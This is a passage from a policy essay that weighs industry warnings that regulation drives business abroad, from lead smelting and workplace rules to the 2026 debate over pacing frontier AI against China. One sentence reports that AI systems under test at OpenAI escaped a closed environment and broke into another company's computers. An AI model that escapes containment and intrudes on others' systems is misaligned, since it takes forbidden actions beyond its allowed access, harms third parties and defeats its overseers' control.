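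Mexico was close and had smelters with room for more batteries. Industry sources told the Commission for Environmental Cooperation that many of these smelters were running at half their permitted capacity or less, so Mexico could take American batteries without building new plants.

No border measure offset the difference between American and Mexican rules. The United States did not even require a tracking document for each shipment of used batteries, though Canada and Mexico did. It could have allowed exports only to smelters that met American limits, which would have removed much of the reason to send batteries to Mexico and protected the families living near the plants there. The American recycler RSR wanted Mexico to adopt the American limits, according to Recycling Today's *RSR Criticizes Mexican Lead Smelting Regulations*. Mexico brought in new rules for its smelters in 2015, but *Improved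 Lead Battery Recycling*, by the campaign group OK International, reports that soil outside the newer of the two Monterrey smelters contained more than ten times as much lead as Mexico's standard allows.

A border measure would not have helped American satellite makers, because the customers they lost were abroad. The United States can tax or block imports, but not a satellite that a French company sells to Indonesia. To remove the disadvantage abroad, it would have needed France and the other producing countries to adopt the same controls.

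## What the past cases show side by side

In most of the disputes described so far, some business did move abroad, but the rule was often only one of several causes, or hardly a cause at all. In the table, *missing* means there is no good evidence on that point.

| Rule | Warning | Did business move abroad? | Did the rule cause it? | Evidence that the claim was strategic | What the rule prevented |
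|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on CFCs, proposed 1980 | European and Japanese makers would take American markets | Very little, after the 1978 spray-can ban | *Missing*: the government never adopted the limits | DuPont fought an offer to tie deeper cuts to foreign action | Nothing; the later treaty prevented over 20 million skin cancers, by a UN estimate |
| EU chemicals law, REACH | Germany would lose over a million jobs | Europe's share of world sales fell | Probably only a small part | Industry paid for forecasts that outside economists could not validate | Forecasts only; one put savings on work-related disease at €92 billion over 30 years |
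| Tobacco advertising ban, Formula One | The sport and British jobs would go to Asia | Some races did; most engineering jobs stayed | Mostly not | The sport's managers controlled the calendar, so the warning was partly a threat | *Missing* |
| EU tar limit on exported cigarettes | Britain would lose up to 10,000 jobs | About 1,000 factory jobs went | In part | BAT exaggerated the losses, and the industry urged unions to raise the alarm | Probably almost nothing |
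| US rules for derivatives, 1998–2000 | Trading would move offshore | *Missing*: no rule took effect | *Missing* | *Missing* | Nothing; a rule might have reduced the losses of 2008 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Foreign companies would list in London | Some small ones did | Yes for small companies, mostly not for large ones | Campaigners had financial interests; internal documents are *missing* | *Missing* |
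| Kyoto Protocol | Exempt countries would gain at America's expense | Yes, China above all | No, since the United States never joined | An oil lobbyist cited a forecast without saying that his group had paid for it | *Missing* |
| EU carbon price | Factories would leave Europe | A little investment did, while the price was low | Probably | Most managers did not expect to leave | French manufacturers cut emissions by 8–12% |
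| US limit on lead in air, 2008 | The recycling industry might not survive | Yes, to Mexico | Probably the main cause | *Missing* | Less lead in American air, but more underweight babies near Mexican plants |
| US export controls on satellites | American makers would lose orders | Yes, to Europe | One of several causes | *Missing* | *Missing* |
| US clean-air and safety rules for cars | Production could stop, and Japanese makers would step in | Yes: Japan's share of sales rose from 4% to 21% in ten years | Hardly at all | Ford reassured its shareholders | Health benefits of the Clean Air Act worth about 100 times its employment costs |

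The United States never imposed the rule in three of these disputes, over CFCs in 1980, derivatives and Kyoto. The other eight rules took effect at least in part. Five of them sent some business abroad: the tar limit, Sarbanes-Oxley, the carbon price, the lead limit and the satellite controls. REACH and the advertising ban may have done so too, while the car rules made almost no difference. **So the warning was right about the direction in at least five cases out of eight.**

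Warnings were much less reliable about the size of the effect. Two of the eight included job forecasts that can be checked against what happened. The forecast of a million lost German jobs was far too high. The forecast for the tar limit was about ten times the number of factory jobs actually lost, and the limit was only one reason for those losses.

The last column has the most gaps, partly because nobody can count illnesses that did not happen. ChemSec takes the skin cancer figure, along with one of 130 million cataract cases, from the UN Environment Programme. The skin cancer figure assumes that without the treaty the ozone layer would have lost 48% of its ozone by 2050. A rule may have done good even where this column has a gap, but a government that can estimate lost jobs and not prevented disease may treat the benefit as zero.

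### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

Eleven disputes are too few to support a general rule, but some studies have compared predicted and actual costs across many regulations. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for eight American workplace rules, including two from the 1970s whose cost predictions people still cite as false alarms.

Factories turn vinyl chloride, a gas that causes a rare liver cancer, into PVC plastic. In October 1974 OSHA cut the limit for the gas in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. According to an industry statement reproduced in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, anything below 50 parts per million would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". OSHA's own technical consultant also thought the limit was unachievable and estimated the cost at about $1 billion. Companies spent between $228 million and $278 million.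 OSHA had given them up to seven years to make the engineering changes, but they complied in about 18 months.

Most of what the companies did was predictable. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated some of the work. But within a year of the rule, the industry had a new "stripping" process that nobody had foreseen, which made the plastic more efficiently and exposed workers to less gas. Production capacity shrank and costs rose, but only modestly.

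Cotton dust damages the lungs of textile workers. In 1978 OSHA cut the dust limit for yarn making from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre to 200, and set looser limits for weaving and other work. It expected the rule to cost the textile industry $280.3 million a year, but the actual cost was about $82.8 million. The share of the workforce with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

OSHA's estimate was too high partly because it overcounted the workers exposed to dust, and partly because it assumed that mills would fit fans and covers to their old machines. Instead, foreign competition was already forcing mills to modernise, and the new machines were faster and gave off less dust. If a mill buys a $10 million machine to keep up with foreign rivals and spends another $1 million on dust controls, the rule has cost it $1 million, and some of the dust reduction came free with the machine.

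Foreign competition therefore made this rule cheaper, contrary to what the competitiveness argument would suggest. But that depended on the mills having money to invest. When OSHA tightened its lead limit in the same year, low lead prices left many small smelters unable to pay for new equipment, and they closed. American textile mills also lost most of their jobs over the following decades to imports and automation, and a rule that cost the whole industry $83 million a year can't explain much of that loss.

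Neither industry seems to have based its case on foreign rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment records objections that the vinyl chloride limit was impossible to meet and would close most plants, that small textile mills could not borrow enough to comply with the cotton dust rule, and that suppliers could not deliver dust-control equipment fast enough. Its list is incomplete, so someone in either industry may have mentioned imports elsewhere. But on this evidence, the two cases test forecasts of cost, which is only the first step of the competitiveness argument.

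In six of the eight cases, industries argued that compliance would be unworkable, but only the lead smelters' objections proved to have much merit. Metal foundries met a limit on formaldehyde mostly by switching to a different resin, which cost them about $6 million a year when OSHA had expected $11.4 million. Hospitals, however, spent somewhat more than OSHA predicted on controlling ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, because many chose to go well below the legal limit. Costly and controversial rules were overrepresented among the eight, so the industries' warnings should have been more likely than usual to prove right.

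### Regulators' own forecasts

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examined regulators' cost forecasts, but not industry's, for 25 environmental and workplace rules, most of them American. An agency has little reason to exaggerate the cost of its own rule, so if regulators' forecasts also tend to be too high, lobbying cannot be the whole explanation.

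The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the actual cost. Regulators' forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of the 25 rules, accurate for five and too low for two, and the researchers could not judge the other six. The version published in 2000 covers 28 rules and shows a similar pattern.

The pattern is weaker for the cost of removing each unit of pollution. The EPA's and OSHA's estimates of that cost were too high for six rules, too low for six and about right for seven. The agencies were often wrong about total cost because they had misjudged how much pollution a rule would remove. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $1 million each, but only 60 comply. The total cost is $60 million, 40% below the forecast, but the public also gets 40% less protection. Similarly, companies spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke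 ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply.

Forecasts can overestimate benefits as well as costs. The Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, reports that later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found benefits overestimated in 10 of 22 cases and underestimated in six. If a cost forecast is lowered because past forecasts were too high, the benefit forecast may need lowering too.

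Regulators' cost forecasts also depend partly on industry's. Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) describes how OSHA estimated what a formaldehyde rule would cost foundries. The agency started from a study commissioned by the Formaldehyde Institute, a trade group with no foundry members, and its own consultant visited two of about 4,000 foundries. Companies usually know more than the agency about their own costs, and they have a reason to correct an estimate that is too low but not one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of EPA water-pollution rules from the 1970s, on which industry submitted most of the comments. The EPA loosened the rules and raised its cost estimates between the first draft and the final version.

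Delay can also make a forecast look worse than it was. If an industry warns that a rule will be ruinous and the government waits five years, engineers may find a cheaper method by then. Critics then treat the warning as a false alarm, even though it might have been roughly right about what the rule would have cost without the delay. Harrington and colleagues think this helps explain the CFC case, where companies searched hard for substitutes while officials were still writing the American rule.

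The errors in regulators' cost estimates have become less one-sided over time. Regulators overestimated the total cost of all five pre-1981 federal rules in the sample. Of the later federal rules that the researchers could judge, regulators overestimated the cost of five, underestimated two and got four about right. The vinyl chloride and cotton dust rules both date from the earlier period, so they are a poor guide to how wrong a forecast is likely to be now.

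### Do frequent overestimates prove bias?

Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that they don't. Simpson worked at the EPA, which made many of the forecasts in question, but his argument is mathematical, so anyone can check it.

Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million, because someone finds a cheap way to comply, and a 20% chance of costing $300 million, because nobody does. The average cost is $100 million. A regulator who forecasts $100 million for every such rule will be right on average but too high for four rules out of five. Dividing the forecast by the actual cost is also misleading. The result is 2 when the rule is cheap and one-third when it is expensive, which averages about 1.7, so the forecasts seem about 70% too high even though they are unbiased.

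Simpson ran a statistical test that avoids both problems. Using 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, he could not rule out that the forecasts were unbiased, but a test on so few pairs could easily miss a moderate bias. He was more confident that the forecasts were inaccurate.

He also summarises earlier surveys. The table gives four, including one by the economist Hart Hodges and one by the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

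| Survey | Forecasts examined | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry's | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Regulators' | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | US regulators' | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | For British rules | 5 | 1 | 2 |

In the largest survey, regulators' forecasts were too high only slightly more often than they were too low. Industry's forecasts look much less accurate, since eleven of the twelve that Hodges examined were more than double the later figure. If an honest forecast has an 80% chance of being too high, as in the example above, twelve honest forecasts would all be too high only about 7% of the time. But Harrington and colleagues object that some of Hodges's comparisons are between an early forecast and a later one, so they do not show what anyone paid. ChemSec's figures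 on the cost of ending CFC production have the same fault.

### Effects on trade and jobs

Even an accurate cost forecast does not show whether business will go abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies that measured what happened to trade, jobs, plant location, productivity and innovation after governments tightened environmental rules. The rules did cause statistically significant harm to regulated firms in the short run. This harm was small compared with general trends in production, and greatest in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

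They also found that strict rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but that the gains do not seem to cover what the rules cost the companies. This supports the modest version of the Porter hypothesis, that rules encourage innovation, and counts against the stronger version, that the innovation usually pays for the rule. Savings like those from the PVC stripping process happen, but a government should not count on them.

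ChemSec cites a 2007 study for the European Commission that covered oil, textiles, power generation and metals. Environmental costs were typically below 2% of production value, and the researchers found no evidence that environmental policy had materially harmed competitiveness or caused companies to relocate. A cost of 2% can still matter to firms with thin profit margins, such as battery recyclers.

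The same study found that managers believed their environmental costs were much higher than they were, so an exaggerated warning can be honest. A manager notices every dollar spent on a filter, and may count the whole price of a new machine as the cost of a rule even if the company needed the machine anyway.

### Which warnings get into the record

Campaigners compiled many of the best-known lists of false alarms. ChemSec first published *Cry Wolf* in 2004, during the fight over REACH, to persuade politicians to discount industry's claims. Public Citizen went too far that same year when it claimed that actual costs had "never" reached the level that industry predicted. Simpson describes a 1980 study for the EPA in which industry overestimated its capital costs for four of five rules, but not for the fifth.

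This does not make the campaigners' examples false. The figures on vinyl chloride and cotton dust come from the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress. Its contractors included Ruth Ruttenberg, whose firm later wrote Public Citizen's report, and Charles River Associates, which had produced climate forecasts for the oil industry. But even an accurate list of false alarms cannot show how many warnings came true.

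The surveys also overlap. Harrington and colleagues reused six cost comparisons from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the Office of Management and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so adding the surveys together would count some rules two or three times. Rules that use tradable permits, fees or similar incentives are also overrepresented. They are rare in practice but made up eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied, and regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. The researchers admit that economists like such rules and so are more interested in studying them.

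Leaving out defeated rules could distort the record in the other direction. Suppose industries warn against 20 proposed rules and are right about 8 of them. Governments drop 6 of those 8 and 2 of the other 12. They adopt the remaining 12, and the warning comes true for 2 of them. A researcher who studied only the adopted rules would conclude that 17% of warnings are right, when the true figure is 40%.

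That example assumes that governments can tell a true warning from a false one. If they instead give way to the best-organised lobby, the rules they drop will be no more harmful to industry than the ones they keep, and the record will not be distorted in this way. The cases only weakly support the assumption that governments can tell the difference. The EPA's 1980 proposal on CFCs stalled mostly for reasons unrelated to trade, and Congress accepted the warning about derivatives without any measurement of how much business might leave.

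Governments also weaken rules after hearing a warning, so an industry forecast that was right about the proposal may be wrong about the final law. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve EPA rules, all of which the agency changed to cut costs before adopting them. The EU gave factories free carbon permits, and the United States gave carmakers extra years to meet the Clean Air Act. The law did not allow the EPA to weaken its 2008 lead limit on grounds of cost, and the battery recyclers' warning about that limit was more accurate than most. This is consistent with concessions having prevented losses elsewhere, but it is a single case. REACH points the other way, because the industry's 2004 forecast already allowed for the EU's concessions and was still far too high.

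### When a warning came true

The warnings that came true were mostly about rules that did not apply to foreign producers in the market where they competed. Mexican smelters did not have to meet the American lead limit, Korean factories could make high-tar cigarettes for Korean smokers, and French satellite makers did not need an American export licence if they avoided American parts. When a rule applied to everything sold in a market, as car exhaust rules did, the warning was much weaker.

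The work also had to be easy to move, or a rival had to be ready to take it over. Trucks could carry old batteries to Mexican smelters that had room for them, and BAT already owned factories in Asia. British racing teams had no reason to leave, because they could build cars in England and fly them to Bahrain.

Business also moved only when the cost was large for the particular firm. Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies far more relative to their value than large ones, and mainly small companies changed where they listed. Free permits and low carbon prices kept the cost small for most European factories, and few of them moved. Where business did move, the government had neither a treaty that bound foreign rivals nor a charge on imports to offset the difference in cost.

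It is easy to find conditions that fit eleven cases once the outcomes are known, so these conditions need support from other evidence. Dechezleprêtre and Sato provide some, because the effects they describe are concentrated in industries where rules cost the most. Their review covers environmental rules, so it is weaker evidence about industries such as finance.

Signs that someone had a strategic motive for a warning are a poor guide to whether the warning was true. BAT exaggerated the job losses from the tar limit, but its Southampton factory did close. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for better evidence, especially about the size of the loss.

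Some warnings correctly predicted specific losses. Satellite makers said foreign customers would stop buying American parts, and tobacco workers named the factory they expected to close. The worst forecasts turned a cost to particular companies into a loss for the whole nation. The German study of REACH, for example, extrapolated from a few interviews to more than a million lost jobs.

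## What AI firms and governments say about the race with China

American technology companies were warning about Chinese competition years before anyone proposed a safety law for advanced AI. They first used the warning to oppose privacy and antitrust laws, and they and their allies later used it to oppose AI rules. In 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, changed position and began asking for limits on their own industry, while President Trump used the warning about China against them.

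### Privacy and antitrust

When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, a news photographer took a picture of his notes. His prepared answer to any proposal to split up the company included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that requiring companies to get consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors". A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people who worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.

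The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected these examples in 2023. It also describes a 2021 paper in which CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, opposed a set of antitrust bills. CCIA said, among other things, that one bill would restrict acquisitions by American giants but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior security officials then sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

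China was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own antitrust law and writing data protection laws at the time these speakers assumed that Chinese companies were free of such rules. AI Now's sources do not establish how well China enforced the data protection laws. Congress passed none of these American bills, so nobody can check how they would have affected American companies.

AI Now calls the antitrust version of the argument cynical. The evidence for that is suggestive but not conclusive, because someone who sincerely feared China might make the same argument against every new rule. But a ban on acquisitions might stop Facebook from buying a promising rival, while a consent rule might leave it with fewer photographs for training its software. These are very different effects on American companies, so anyone who gives the same warning about both rules needs to explain how each would help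 a Chinese company.

Facebook, by then called Meta, also paid to spread the message. The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that the company gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The group began by opposing antitrust bills, so only part of that money can have gone toward AI.

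The same article gives some evidence that the message worked. The investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their tone when he brought up China. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said his party would not support any meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American dominance. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, thought that experienced lobbyists talked about China so much because it was effective. They would have had that reason to use the argument whether or not they believed it.

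### From licensing to "disastrous"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

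In March 2025, when the White House invited proposals for its AI action plan, OpenAI asked for relief from hundreds of proposed state laws and for protection of its freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect training on copyrighted material.

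Anthropic cited the race with China when it asked for more government involvement. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reports that the company wanted the government to tighten limits on chip exports and test models for national security risks. She adds that testing would have changed little for Anthropic. The company also asked for a huge expansion of electricity supply, which would have helped all American developers.

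Altman had some new facts to justify his change of position. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low price, so the American lead looked smaller than it had in 2023. But OpenAI's interests had changed too. It had far more customers and stronger competitors, and a new president had just repealed the previous administration's order on AI safety. Either the new facts or the new interests could explain the reversal, so it does not show that Altman was insincere in either year.

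### Blocking state laws and delaying Europe's

Because the United States had no general federal law on AI safety, most new rules came from the states. In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 relied mostly on economic arguments about innovation, according to Responsible Statecraft. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters, but the governor vetoed it. National security arguments seemed to have more influence in Washington.

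In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a mass of state laws would help China. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order described a race for supremacy that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

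The case against state laws usually combines two complaints. One is that companies cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules, which would be true even if China had no AI industry. A single federal law as strict as California's would solve this problem. The other is that strict rules of any kind would let China catch up, and a federal law would not answer that. **Someone who wants to block state laws without putting a federal law in their place is therefore relying on more than the first complaint.**

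European companies made a similar request about the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to how dangerous its uses are. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they feared falling behind rivals in America as well as China. But the Act applies to any AI system sold in Europe, so an American company selling AI software to a German bank has to follow it too. As with REACH, this makes the competitiveness argument weaker when companies are competing for customers inside Europe.

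The companies had a better reason for delay, because the EU had not finished the technical standards setting out how to comply. The European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026. A delay until the standards are ready addresses that complaint but not the fear of foreign rivals.

### Similarities to tobacco and oil

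In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare arguments about AI with those about tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence before governments acted, which sounded reasonable but protected their business. The researchers see the same danger in demands for a very high standard of proof before regulating AI. They recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to report on their models.

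The comparison with tobacco is useful, but it concerns a different argument, that more evidence is needed. A company can make that argument without mentioning foreign rivals, as the tobacco companies usually did. Also, unlike tobacco executives, several AI industry leaders have said publicly for years that their product could be extremely dangerous.

AI Now Institute researchers noted in 2025 that technology companies, which had at first used the race mainly to resist rules, were now also using it to ask for public money, land and electricity. They said OpenAI had threatened to move its business if the American government did not support it enough. This resembles Bernie Ecclestone's warning that Formula One would go to Asia, because in both cases whoever made the forecast could also decide whether it came true.

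### The developers ask for limits

Anthropic had mostly supported laws that required developers to publish safety information, but its position had hardened by June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too fast for slow political institutions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he now wanted outside experts to test the most capable models and a government agency to have the power to block dangerous ones, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft.

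In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into another company's computers. Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of the leading developers signed a letter asking the American government to support ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. By 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described this as the company's public position.

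Three days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries.

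Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he thought the extra time would have been of little use. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because of the July break-in.

He made the proposal more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Under this limit, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) describes it, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to make future models more capable. The developer could use that time for safety tests, and a regulator could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop the training or release of a model that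 lacked safeguards to match its abilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

OpenAI's founders Altman and Greg Brockman published a shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a starting measure of capability. Their proposal is less definite than Amodei's because it names no law or regulator. In substance, though, Altman had moved back towards his 2023 position.

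Altman and Brockman also said that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being at a "competitive disadvantage". DuPont reasoned similarly in 1986 when it backed an international limit on CFCs. A company that fears losing customers to less careful rivals can ask the government not to regulate it, or to regulate its rivals as well.

### How Trump and Amodei use the same fear

Trump rejected the September proposals within two days. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) attributes his position to concern that the balance of power would shift if China kept advancing while America slowed.

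Amodei shares much of this fear. He wrote that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", and he wants to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". He disagrees with Trump about how to use that lead. If the United States is nine months ahead and the chip limits add six more, American developers could spend six months on safety and still be nine months ahead.

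That calculation assumes that the chip limits work and that rivals do not use the delay to catch up in other ways, which the next section examines. The calculation also gives China a reason to distrust the plan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications commentator quoted by Global Times, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in opposing chip limits, but the objection is serious because a government is less likely to accept inspections from a rival that has announced a plan to widen its lead.

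### Who would benefit

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks said Anthropic was encouraging state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law the company supported put its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

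The argument resumed after Amodei's November essay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article from Freedom Bunker, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He said only developers with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would end up writing them and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the regulators.

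Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups. According to The Decoder, it would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that builds a video tool would fall far below these thresholds, so Sacks's charge is weak as a claim about start-ups in general.

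The argument is stronger when applied to the few companies that might challenge the leaders. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, compliance would take a larger share of revenue from a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold than from one that earns $50 billion. Congress could reduce the problem by making the duties heavier as companies grow.

Coordination between developers could also help the leaders at the expense of their customers. Amodei thinks governments may need to exempt safety agreements from parts of antitrust law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. If four companies agree not to release more capable models for three months, they have time to test them, but none has to worry about losing customers to the others in the meantime. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".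 A regulator would have to make sure that the companies agreed only on safety and not on prices.

The table gives the main interests on each side.

| Who | What they want | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding rules for the largest developers, and fewer chips for China | Rivals who have to slow down too, and weaker Chinese competition |
| OpenAI | Shared safety standards | Less risk of losing customers when it pauses |
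| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | Looser export limits | More sales abroad |
| Investors in AI start-ups | Fewer state laws | Lower costs for companies they own |
| Chinese government | An end to American chip limits | Better hardware for Chinese developers |
| Trump | No forced slowdown | Political credit for investment and growth |

Anthropic's commercial interest is easiest to see on the issue of chip limits. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the company's head of national security policy said that American hardware should not help Chinese data centres to reach the frontier "or to compete with U.S. companies". Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, so a limit that makes them worse or scarcer would help Anthropic keep customers even if it did nothing for safety.

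The American developers would also gain from action against *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling models such as Claude and GPT, according to KPBS. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Both governments were defending their own companies. Even if distillation is common, it can still harm the company whose model is copied.

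Nvidia has the opposite interest. AI Now Institute researchers report that Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy with export limits, which closed off a large market. Nvidia has argued that the limits push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Executives at Nvidia, which sells chips, and Anthropic, which buys them, all say they want America to stay ahead, but each company recommends the policy that suits its own business.

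### Signs of sincerity

Companies have spent heavily on elections on both sides of the debate over AI rules. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, Brockman and others started a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donations show how much the donors care about the rules, but not whether they expect China to win, because a company will also spend money to defeat a rule that would merely raise its costs. Brockman's views are especially hard to infer because he later signed OpenAI's call for limits.

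A company's warnings about China are more credible when it gives something up to act on them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies, at a cost it estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This fits its stated fear of helping China, though it also makes distillation, in which rivals train their own models on Anthropic's outputs, harder.

Trump's chip policy is harder to reconcile with his version of the race claim. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Someone who believed a few months' delay could lose a decisive race would normally hesitate to sell the rival faster hardware. Supporters of the sales replied that China would stay dependent on American technology if it kept buying American chips. That strategy is coherent, but it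 depends on American companies being far enough ahead to share some of their best equipment.

The developers have also slowed some of their own work. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). La Nación reports that the company also bars a new frontier model from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research, and that it moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which its founders said came at "a real competitive cost".

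How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on its lead. Amodei estimated that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If a six-week delay set Anthropic back by a full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. Anthropic's American rivals are closer, usually within a few months, and Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have chosen something that set it back less. But outsiders cannot verify that Anthropic could have started training in November, and better security also protects a valuable product from theft.

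The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic sets a good example on safety but also encourages other companies to race by racing itself. He accepts that it sometimes gives up short-term profit for its principles, but says it doesn't always. He also notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic is seeking one convenient set of rules, because without such a law states could impose stricter duties on it than Congress does.

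Statements inside a company can show whether its leaders tell lawmakers one thing and their staff another. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in September Altman told an all-staff meeting at OpenAI that the company might slow its work, perhaps together with other developers. This matched what he was saying in public. However, he must have known that the speech would probably leak, and many of his listeners were already worried about safety, so he had reasons to say it whether or not he meant it.

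Both companies also had investors to consider, since both had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. By the test Coleman applied to oil companies, this warning is at least consistent with what Amodei tells politicians. But companies selling shares list almost every risk they can think of, because they are more likely to be sued for leaving one out than for including it.

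Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the training delay and called for a legal speed limit. The rise suggests that investors did not expect either the delay or a speed limit to make the company lose its business to Google or a Chinese rival, but the evidence is weak because the share price had been swinging widely since trading began the week before.

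## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead in AI?

It depends on the rule. A rule that makes developers publish safety documents costs them some money and staff time. A rule that holds back a finished model keeps it from customers, but the developer still has it. A rule that limits computing power, or stops a developer from using one model to build the next, slows the technology itself. **The race claim is weak against paperwork, doubtful against release delays and much stronger against limits on development.**

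### How far behind China is

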